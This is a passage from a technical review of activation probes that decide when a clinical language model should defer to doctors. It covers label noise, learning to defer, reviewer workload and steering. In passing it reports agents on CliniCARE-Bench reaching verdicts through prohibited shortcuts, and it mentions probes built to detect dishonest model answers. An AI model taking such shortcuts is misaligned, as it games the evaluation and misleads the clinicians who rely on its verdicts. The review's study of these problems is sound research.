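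A difference-of-means probe avoids this particular problem. Suppose that a share a of the cases marked wrong are true errors, and a share b of those marked right. Each group's mean is then a mixture of the two true means, μ₁ for errors and μ₀ for right answers, and their difference is

[aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀] − [bμ₁ + (1 − b)μ₀] = (a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The direction is unchanged and only its length shrinks, although a small sample will still add random error.

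### When errors go missing in terse notes

The formula fails if labellers miss more errors in some notes than in others. For example, in a ward with 500 long notes and 500 short ones, labellers might miss most of the errors in the short ones because there is too little text to check an answer against.

| | Long notes | Terse notes |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of error | 6% | 10% |
| Share of errors that labellers miss | 10% | 60% |
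| Risk that the probe learns | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Decision with the threshold at 0.05 | review | answer |

The doctor reads the safer notes, while the riskier ones go out unread with 50 errors among them. Lowering the threshold below 0.04 would send the doctor everything, and no threshold would send the terse notes first. The probe would have an AUROC of 0.54 when tested on labels from the same labellers, but 0.43, which is worse than chance, on the true labels.

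Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found this pattern in British health records. Doctors test patients with diabetes for kidney damage much more often than other patients, with an odds ratio of about 10 for a urine test within six months. Early kidney disease is therefore more likely to go unrecorded in people without diabetes, and a model trained on the records underestimates their risk.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues treat each patient's disease stage as hidden and assume that it can only get worse. From the test results, they estimate how many early cases doctors would have found if they had tested everyone as often as diabetics, then retrain the prediction model on the adjusted outcomes. For patients without diabetes, the ratio of observed to predicted cases improved from 1.55 to 1.01. It improved similarly in a simulation, from 1.34 to 1.02, which is stronger evidence because the true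 stage was known. The method also needs repeated test results, and few hospitals have comparable data for a language model's answers.

### Correcting the loss

If the noise is class-dependent and the hospital knows r0 and r1, it can correct for them during fitting. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss for each case with one that is right on average. Let L₁ be the loss if the answer is truly wrong, −log p for a logistic probe with score p, and let L₀ be the loss if it is truly right, −log(1 − p). The corrected losses are

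- for the label "wrong": [(1 − r0)L₁ − r1L₀] / (1 − r0 − r1)
- for the label "right": [(1 − r1)L₀ − r0L₁] / (1 − r0 − r1).

For example, suppose that r0 = 0 and r1 = 0.4, and that the probe assigns a 0.10 probability of error to an answer that is wrong. With a clean label, the loss would be 2.30. The corrected loss is 3.77 if the labeller catches the error and 0.11 if the labeller misses it. Since labellers catch 60% of errors, the average corrected loss is 0.6 × 3.77 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 2.30, the same as with a clean label. The correction gives more weight to the errors that labellers catch to make up for those they miss.

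Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected logistic loss is still convex, so every local minimum is a global one. But their error bound grows as r0 + r1 approaches 1, because a few labels then carry very large weights. The L2 penalty also becomes more important, because the corrected loss for a caught error falls without limit as the probe's score for it approaches 1.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known noise rates the bottleneck in using methods that correct for label noise. Natarajan and colleagues assume known rates in their proofs but tune them by cross-validation in their experiments. They report over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted.

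A hospital can sometimes estimate the noise rates from the noisy data. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) uses the fact that a noise rate can't exceed the probability of the corresponding noisy label. If r0 = 0 and the model is certain to be wrong on some notes, the highest probability the probe learns is 1 − r1. Few hospitals could count on having such notes. If the riskiest notes have a true risk of only 0.5 and r1 is 0.4, the highest learned probability is 0.3, and the hospital would wrongly estimate r1 as 0.7. It would then set its threshold at 0.015 instead of 0.03 and review notes with a true risk as low as 2.5%.

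Asking experts to recheck a sample is safer but slow. If the model is wrong on 100 of 2,000 notes and labellers miss 40 of those errors, the 40 are among the 1,940 notes marked as right. Rechecking 500 of those notes would find about 10 of the missed errors.

When label noise depends on the case, the same kind of correction requires the flip rates for each individual case, as *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) explains. In the example with terse notes, a hospital could estimate separate rates for long and terse notes, but only if it already suspected that length mattered.

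### Right on average, wrong for individual patients

Apart from Mishra and colleagues' fully shuffled control, none of the probe experiments described so far flips a known share of the training labels. The closest evidence comes from logistic regression on patient data. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) took five clinical datasets, treated their labels as true, and relabelled 5%, 20% or 40% of the positives as negative. They fitted each model with and without Natarajan's correction. The table shows error rates with 40% relabelled, which matches the example of r0 = 0 and r1 = 0.4.

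| Dataset | Patients | Uncorrected, noisy labels | Corrected, noisy labels | Uncorrected, true labels | Corrected, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock (eICU) | 3,456 | 28.2% | 33.5% | 41.0% | 24.3% |
| Shock (MIMIC) | 15,254 | 27.4% | 32.5% | 34.9% | 20.1% |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 30.0% | 36.5% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| Mortality | 20,334 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 33.2% | 19.4% |
| SUPPORT | 9,696 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 44.2% | 33.9% |

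The correction works well here, partly because Nagaraj and colleagues gave it the right noise rates. But a builder who had only the noisy labels would have chosen the uncorrected model on all five datasets. Much of the improvement may come from the cutoff. The uncorrected model scores a case with true probability p at 0.6p, which exceeds the 0.5 cutoff only when p is above 0.83, so the model misses many positive cases. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 might have produced a similar improvement.

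Nagaraj and colleagues focus more on individual patients. They use "regret" for cases where a prediction looks right according to the noisy label but is actually wrong, or the reverse. With 40% of positives hidden, this affected just under 20% of cases on every dataset, with or without the correction. For an uncorrected model, this follows from the definition, because a prediction's apparent and real correctness differ exactly when the label is wrong. The figure is the share of wrong labels, which no way of fitting the model could reduce.

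The result still matters, because any patient with a negative label might actually be positive. Nagaraj and colleagues call this a lottery of mistakes, and about 70% of patients faced this uncertainty at the highest noise level. The more dangerous kind of regret is a wrong prediction that appears right, which they call overreliance. Correction reduced overreliance on every dataset, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because on three datasets the uncorrected overreliance is higher than total regret, which their definitions don't allow.

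They also propose a way to find the affected cases:

1. Use the noise rates to estimate the probability that each label is wrong.
2. Draw a plausible set of flips from those probabilities, and undo them.
3. Refit the model on the resulting labels.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often each case comes out as a mistake.

Nagaraj and colleagues used this count, which they call ambiguity, to decide when to abstain on one of the shock datasets. With 20% noise and 40% of cases withheld, the error rate among the remaining cases was 6.6% lower than when they used the model's own probabilities. But the count requires a noisy label for each new case, and a hospital doesn't have one when it decides whether to defer. In a second experiment, on DNA, they instead measured how often the refitted models disagreed with the original one. This measure doesn't require a label. To use it with a linear probe,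 a hospital would need a realistic noise model but little compute, because it could refit the probe a hundred times on stored activations without running the language model again.

### Outcomes that treatment hides

Sometimes a true label never exists. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors limited treatment or another condition such as organ failure intervened, so nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued care.

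Shen and colleagues warn that labeling these patients as failures to recover would mostly train a model to predict when doctors give up. Instead, they had three to five experts estimate each patient's chance of regaining consciousness and surviving to discharge if treatment had continued. For some patients, the estimates fell on both sides of 1%, a level at which families and doctors may discuss ending treatment. Shen and colleagues think this disagreement may reflect real uncertainty, because there is no observable outcome that could prove an estimate wrong.

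The table compares a neural network trained only on observed outcomes with one that they pulled strongly towards the experts' averages.

| Training | AUROC, observed outcomes | Brier score, observed outcomes | Mean distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The two models have similar AUROCs but give very different probabilities. Among patients with observed outcomes, 68% recovered, so predicting a 68% chance for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.218, much better than the aligned model's score. The other model gives patients with hidden outcomes a far better chance of recovery than the experts do. We can't know which model is closer to the truth for those patients, because the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to limit treatment.

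A probe on a language model would have the same problem if the model predicted recovery. Suppose the model predicts a patient won't recover, doctors withdraw treatment, and the labeller marks the prediction as right because the patient died. The probe then learns to treat pessimistic predictions as reliable. Excluding such patients would avoid the false labels, but only 43% of this cohort would remain, and the probe's training data would lack the patients doctors were most pessimistic about.

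### Testing against wrong labels

Wrong labels in a test set can make a probe look better or worse than it is. Under class-dependent noise the effect on AUROC has a simple form. If a is again the share of true errors among cases marked wrong, b the share among cases marked right, and A the true AUROC, then the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5).

Suppose that the model is wrong on 5% of notes and the probe's true AUROC is 0.85.

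| Mistakes in the test labels | a | b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 40% of errors marked right | 1 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 5% of right answers marked wrong | 0.51 | 0 | 0.68 |

Labeling 40% of the errors as right barely changes the measured AUROC, because those errors are a tiny share of all the answers labeled right. Labeling 5% of the right answers as errors distorts it far more, because right answers are so common that almost half of the answers labeled as errors are then actually right.

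Missed errors are the bigger danger for calibration. On a balanced test set where labellers miss 40% of errors, a probe that gives the true probabilities would have an ECE of 0.20. A probe that underestimates every risk by 40% would appear perfectly calibrated, and Platt scaling on those labels would push the accurate probe towards the same underestimates. Selective risk would also look 40% lower than it is, so finding no errors in 59 randomly chosen notes would support an upper limit of 8.3% on the error rate, not 5%.

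The conformal limit on the share of errors that get through is less sensitive to wrong labels. If labellers miss errors at random, the ones they find still have typical scores, so the threshold remains valid. If they mostly miss errors in terse notes, and the probe gives those notes low scores, the threshold is too high and too many errors get through.

Test labels from a language model can strongly favour methods that resemble that model. Chen and colleagues tested detectors of unsupported answers against human labels and several noisy versions of those labels. One detector was a language-model judge with a few worked examples in its prompt, and another was a fine-tuned model. None were activation probes. The table gives F1, which balances finding unsupported answers against avoiding false alarms.

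| Test labels | Judge with examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Verdicts of a language-model judge | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| 15% taken from individual annotators who dissented | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| 15% replaced by other dissenting labels | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.613 | 0.620 |

The score of 0.929 mostly measures agreement between two nearly identical judges. The judge that supplied the labels differed from the judge under test only in having no examples, and about a quarter of its labels were wrong. Random label flips lowered the score rather than inflating it, because even a good detector can't predict them.

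Noise in the training labels did less damage. With human test labels, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of noise. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between case-dependent noise and random flips in this experiment, although the paper's introduction describes case-dependent noise as especially harmful.

Probe results may be inflated in the same way, since a probe can learn a judge's biases along with its correct verdicts. Stacey and colleagues compared two automatic judges and showed that a probe fitted to one judge's ratings can fail when tested against the other's. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have scored higher by reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes.

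### Leaving out the difficult cases

Builders who distrust their labels sometimes test only on cases with clear labels. This removes many wrong labels, but also the cases a deferral system most needs to handle.

Liu, Seedat and Ive (2022), in *Modeling Disagreement in Automatic Data Labelling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, show how different those cases can be. They studied 65,833 radiology reports that two rule-based programs, CheXpert and NegBio, had labelled as positive, negative or uncertain for edema (fluid build-up). The programs disagreed on about 4% of the reports. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on CheXpert's labels.

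| Test reports | Accuracy of the three classifiers |
|---|---|
| Both programs agree | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Programs disagree, CheXpert's label counts | 0.47 to 0.58 |
| Programs disagree, NegBio's label counts | 0.26 to 0.29 |

Dropping the disputed reports would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the omission is easy to overlook. The classifiers were also less accurate on disputed reports when they were trained and tested on the same program's labels, which suggests that those reports are harder to classify, beyond any difference in labelling rules. Even when the programs agree, a label may be wrong. CheXpert builds on NegBio, so the two may make some of the same mistakes, and Liu and colleagues had no labels from human experts to check against.

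Other filters serve a legitimate purpose but still make the results unsuitable for assessing deferral probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers and tested them on a balanced set. They kept only cases where the language model knew the right answer, so that the probes would detect a property such as dishonesty rather than ignorance. A hospital's deferral probe has to work on the cases this filter removes, where the model doesn't know the answer.

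The effect of leaving out disputed cases depends on where the model's errors are. Suppose a model makes 70 errors on 1,000 notes, and two reviewers disagree about 100 of the notes. The probe flags 15 of the 35 errors in those 100 notes and 30 of the 35 in the other 900. It finds 86% of errors when tested only on the notes where the reviewers agree, but 64% across all 1,000. Filtering can also make little difference, as when Mishra and colleagues removed their least faithful rewrites and the results hardly changed. A builder can measure the effect by reporting results with and without the disputed cases, and by having a third reviewer settle a sample of them.

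## Deferring to clinicians and what the hand-over achieves

The cost calculations so far assume that the doctor who receives a note always judges it correctly. In practice, doctors make mistakes, run out of time and sometimes lack the same information the model lacked. A probe can therefore identify the model's errors and still prevent few of them.

### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, and e the probability that the reviewer's answer to the same case is wrong. If an error costs C and a review costs c, answering costs Cp on average and deferring costs Ce + c. Deferring is cheaper when

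p − e > c / C.

With the earlier costs of 20 and 1, deferring is worthwhile only if the model is at least 5 percentage points more likely to be wrong than the reviewer. If e, the reviewer's probability of error, is zero, this is Chow's rule. If doctors have the same 4% chance of getting any note wrong, the threshold for p, the model's probability of error, rises from 0.05 to 0.09.

The rule can reverse the order of the notes when e varies between them. In the earlier example of 1,000 notes, 80 had an error probability of 0.50 and 120 had one of 0.15. Suppose the 80 notes contain contradictions, so that doctors get 48% of them wrong but 2% of the 120 wrong. If there is time for 80 reviews, sending the 80 riskiest notes prevents 1.6 errors on average, while sending 80 of the other 120 prevents 10.4.

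Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this approach learning to defer. They train the model and the deferral rule together, taking into account how accurate the person who receives the case is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more class that the model can choose. If q is the model's probability for each class, y the right answer and m the human's answer, the loss for one case is

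−log q(y) − [m = y] log q(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. At the optimum, q(defer) is proportional to the human's chance of being right, and q for each answer is proportional to that answer's probability. For example, if the two possible answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the human is right 90% of the time, the three outputs are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the system defers.

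A hospital that uses a frozen language model could instead fit a second probe to predict the reviewer's errors and subtract its estimate from the first probe's. Labels for the second probe would be hard to get, because doctors would have to answer a sample of notes, including ones the system would not defer, and someone would have to judge their answers. If the doctors get 4% wrong, 500 notes provide only 20 examples of reviewer error.

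### Fifty reviews a day

Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 notes a day and its reviewers can read 50. On a normal day the probe flags 50 notes, of which 20 contain errors. Then it starts flagging 150 a day, perhaps because a new note template has raised the scores of error-free notes, or because the model is making more errors. Assume that reviewers read flagged notes in order of arrival and find every error in the notes they read.

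| | Normal day | More false alarms | More errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes flagged | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Errors among them | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Errors found in 50 reviews | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Flagged errors not reviewed that day | 0 | 13 | 40 |
| Reviews that find an error | 40% | 13% | 40% |

If the other 100 notes wait, the queue reaches 500 after five days, which is ten days of work. If they go out unread, the threshold no longer means what the hospital intended. The last row helps distinguish the two causes. If the share of useful reviews falls sharply, the threshold has probably drifted and needs resetting. If that share holds steady while flags triple, the hospital needs more reviewers or should stop using the model's answers for those notes.

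Reviewers could also read all 150 flagged notes, spending a third of the usual time on each. This would find more errors than carefully reviewing the first 50 to arrive, if the rushed reviewers missed fewer than two thirds of the errors. But they might also change correct answers, and between 90 and 130 of the notes have one.

Choosing which 50 notes to read is usually better than reading the first 50 that arrive. The best choice is the 50 with the largest p − e, so the threshold depends on which other notes arrived that day. A note that would be reviewed on Monday may not be reviewed on Tuesday, even though its risk is the same.

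### Withholding codes from veterinary notes

An early system of this kind came from veterinary medicine, where few clinics assign diagnostic codes to their notes. In *DeepTag*, Nie, Zehnder and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent neural network on about 100,000 notes from a university animal hospital to assign 42 disease categories. They then added DeepTag-abstain, a three-layer network that estimates how accurate a note's codes will be, so the system can leave the least certain notes to human coders.

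Nie and colleagues tried four inputs for this second network, namely the confidence in each code, the probabilities, the raw scores behind them, and the hidden states summarising the note. The version in their main comparison uses the confidence scores, so it isn't a probe on activations. As it withheld more notes, from none to 90%, accuracy on the remaining notes rose faster than with a fixed confidence formula. They show this only as curves, without giving the numbers, and report that some of the learned versions did not beat the formula.

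Two design choices limit what a hospital can learn from the study. The abstention network was fitted on the same notes as the tagger, where the tagger probably made fewer errors than it would on new notes. The design also relies on notes in use resembling the training notes, and the tagger did worse when they didn't. It got every code right on 48.4% of notes from the university hospital but only 17.4% of notes from a private practice. Precision for tumours fell from 92% to 28%, probably in part because the university hospital is a cancer centre.

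These tests dropped the withheld notes from the average instead of passing them to a human coder. Nie and colleagues suggested that a later version should account for the cost and accuracy of human coders and defer only when a person would improve the result, which is the aim of learning to defer.

### Handing over a report with reasons

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that reads radiology reports, decides whether a disorder is present, and gives the reviewer the model's reasoning along with each deferred case. They chose open models partly because proprietary ones don't give access to internal states.

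Their 13-billion-parameter model writes a probability and the main reason for and against diagnosing the disorder. A small neural network then takes the final layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens the model wrote, and estimates the probability of the disorder. The system defers the cases whose estimate is closest to 0.5. The network predicts the disorder, unlike the deferral probes described earlier, which predict the model's error.

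The main test used 100 reports of spinal scans, each checked for three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the spine. AUARC (area under the accuracy-rejection curve) is the accuracy on the cases not deferred, averaged over all deferral rates.

| Source of the probability | F1 | AUARC | ECE | Reweighted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.88 | 0.988 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Network on activations | 0.93 | 0.997 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
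| Mean of the two | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The activations clearly gave better probabilities than the model's own text. About 95% of the labels are negative, so a system that always answered "absent" and deferred at random would have an AUARC of about 0.95, which makes the reported 0.997 less impressive. The imbalance also makes the ECE of 0.01 look better than it is, because nearly all cases fall in the lowest bin. Strong and colleagues therefore recompute the ECE with 30% of the weight spread evenly over the ten bins. This gives more influence to the uncertain cases in the middle, which a deferral system has to sort.

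When the system defers few cases, the preferred method is to use the activation score to choose which cases to defer, and to answer the rest with the mean of that score and the model's written score. If the activations give 0.9 and the model writes 0.2, the mean is 0.55, so the answer is "present". The system doesn't defer the case, because 0.9 is far from 0.5. A probe fitted to predict errors in the final answer could learn to treat such a disagreement as a sign of error.

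They also tested the hand-over on people. Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 most uncertain cases. Each participant answered first. If the answer differed from the model's, the participant saw the model's reasons and could change the answer. Every participant became more accurate with this guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

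The pilot doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning that the model disagreed, which alone might prompt a useful second look. Participants got no help when they and the model made the same mistake. A specialist might also gain less, or do worse by anchoring on the model's answer, a bias that Strong and colleagues say clinicians need training to resist.

### Pointing to the doubtful passage

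*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) scores every token in a discharge summary, which would let a system highlight the passages most likely to be wrong, rather than flag the whole summary and leave the doctor to find them. The study used 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model, in which medical experts had marked every statement that the hospital record didn't support.

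They run each finished summary through a frozen model twice, once with the hospital record in front of it and once without. For each token they compute, among other things,

log P(token | record and earlier text) − log P(token | earlier text).

If the record lists metoprolol, the probability of that word might rise from 0.001 to 0.30, a difference of 5.7 in natural log probability. For a drug the record never mentions, the probability might stay at 0.001, a difference of zero. Xiao and colleagues combine this difference with measures of attention, layer activations and neighbouring words, using up to 454 features for the smaller models. A classifier trained on the experts' marks turns the features into a score.

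The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of highlighted tokens that are unsupported, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. Highlighting tokens at random would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the model's, which is the share of unsupported tokens in each.

| Summaries | Model that reads them | Best of eight other methods | Logistic regression | Best tree-based classifier |
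|---|---|---|---|---|
| By doctors | BioMistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| By doctors | OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| By a language model | BioMistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| By a language model | OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Reverse probing had an advantage over most of the other methods because it was trained on the experts' marks and they were not. Logistic regression did consistently worse than the tree-based classifiers, which can use combinations of features. It made almost no use of the comparison between the two passes, which was the most consistent signal for the other classifiers.

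In the language model's summaries, which are the ones a deferral system would check, about seven in ten highlighted tokens would be false alarms. Highlighting may still save time, because its precision of 0.29 is about 14 times that of random highlighting. But these summaries contained only 1.14 unsupported passages each on average, so a test on 20 of them includes about 23 such passages. Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether highlighting helps a reviewer. It can't mark an omission, such as a missing allergy, and a doctor who trusts the highlights might skim the rest.

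### When models abstain by themselves

A probe would be unnecessary if models withheld doubtful answers on their own. Machcha and colleagues found that giving a model an explicit option to abstain consistently made its abstention safer on medical exam questions, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. But in MedQAbstain, another 2026 benchmark, models often answered even when they could abstain.

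*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on MIMIC-IV hospital records. An agent searches a patient's record and answers an audit question with "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer is "lack of data" if nobody measured creatinine in that time, and "medically ambiguous" if creatinine was measured but the patient is on long-term dialysis, so the usual thresholds don't apply.

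The 16 systems gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of 750 cases. All of them answered too readily, saying yes or no to unresolvable cases more often than they withheld a verdict on resolvable ones. A correct verdict could also follow a poor investigation. Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points when Chatrath and colleagues excluded verdicts that an agent had reached by a prohibited shortcut.

Three language-model systems supplied the reference verdicts, and all three agreed on only 556 of the cases. Clinicians checked a sample and settled the 11 cases where all three differed. If the reference systems also answer too readily, some cases marked "yes" or "no" should have been deferrals, and the tested models may overcommit more than the benchmark shows.

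### Asking for information or asking a doctor

The two kinds of unresolved case that Chatrath and colleagues describe call for different actions. A missing test result may be easy to obtain, while conflicting findings need someone with better judgement. A probe that predicts only the model's error can give both cases the same score.

Suppose the model has a 0.30 chance of error on each of two notes, and requesting a test result costs 0.2. On the first note, the result would lower the model's chance of error to 0.02, and a doctor without the result would have a 0.20 chance of error. On the second, the result would change nothing, but a doctor would have only a 0.05 chance of error. With the earlier costs for errors and reviews, the expected costs are as follows.

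| Action | Missing result | Conflicting findings |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask for the result, then answer | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Defer to a doctor | 5.0 | 2.0 |

To choose well, the system needs to predict how much each action would reduce the risk of error. A direction that detects unanswerable questions, like the one Lavi and colleagues found, might trigger a request for missing information. Builders could get labels for the benefit of asking by hiding part of a complete record and checking whether the model's answer improves when they restore it.

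In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) used a similar design to test whether models choose well between these actions. They took 50 synthetic patients and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence about each, which gave 200 cases. Three models from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families could diagnose, ask for one more item or defer. The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the cases. The Qwen model asked for more evidence in half the cases where it had already seen all of it.

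When Qwen's response was a request for more evidence and more was available, Yang and Wu gave it either the item it selected or a random one. It then made a diagnosis 68% of the time with the selected item and 57% with a random one, though this difference could be due to chance. Diagnoses made with the selected item were no more accurate (65%, compared with 67% for a random item). The selected evidence may have made Qwen more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable.

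A version of Qwen that could only diagnose or abstain made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With three actions, Qwen avoided 14 of those errors but no longer reached a correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 cases. The reported rates imply that it also gained 16 correct diagnoses and made 12 new errors, for totals of 78 correct and 30 wrong. Selective risk therefore rose from 23% to 28%.

Some of the 43 lost diagnoses may have been reasonable deferrals, because the model may have guessed correctly with little evidence. We can't tell from the data, which include the right diagnosis for each patient but no label for when a doctor should take over. A learning-to-defer system would need a comparison between the model and a doctor.

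### From a detected error to a corrected one

Deferral would matter less if a system could use the probe's signal to correct the model directly. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using a set of 400 patient messages and invented cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A logistic probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written replies flagged only 65 of the 144.

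Basu and colleagues call this a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but they calculated it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different kind of quantity. Much of the gap also came from the original scorer, which searched for keywords and so did not count advice such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. A better scorer raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 apparent misses were probably scoring errors.

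Some of the probe's success could also come from detecting whether a case was invented. Doctors invented 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of 0.83, which is lower than the probe's.

The researchers then tried to turn missed hazards into detected ones by changing activations while the model wrote its reply. They ran the first two tests in the table on Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of medical concepts, and the others on Qwen.

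| Change to the activations | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features from a sparse autoencoder increased | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift towards detected hazards at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shift towards detected hazards at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

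The last two rows show the results of adding a difference-of-means direction from missed to detected hazards, at the strength that worked best. Even the better result left 60 hazards uncorrected. The keyword scorer also decided which hazards counted as missed, so this direction may partly reflect how the model phrases its advice. The counts cover only hazards, so they don't show how many harmless messages would become false alarms if the direction were added.

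Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to send cases to a person instead. A flag is useful when the probe indicates a hazard but the model's reply doesn't. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.982 implies that it detects about 91% of hazards at a 5% false-alarm rate. Under the original scoring, it would then flag about 72 of the 79 hazards the model missed and 11 of the 216 harmless cases the model handled correctly. A reviewer who recognised half of the flagged hazards would correct 36, nearly twice as many as the best change to the activations did. These estimates assume that the probe detects the hazards the model missed as reliably as the others, which Basu and colleagues don't report.

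Nobody has tested that hand-over. Of these clinical studies, only Strong and colleagues' pilot had people decide deferred cases, and those people were researchers reading archived reports. None was a trial that measured patients' health, clinicians' workload or the delay a deferral causes.
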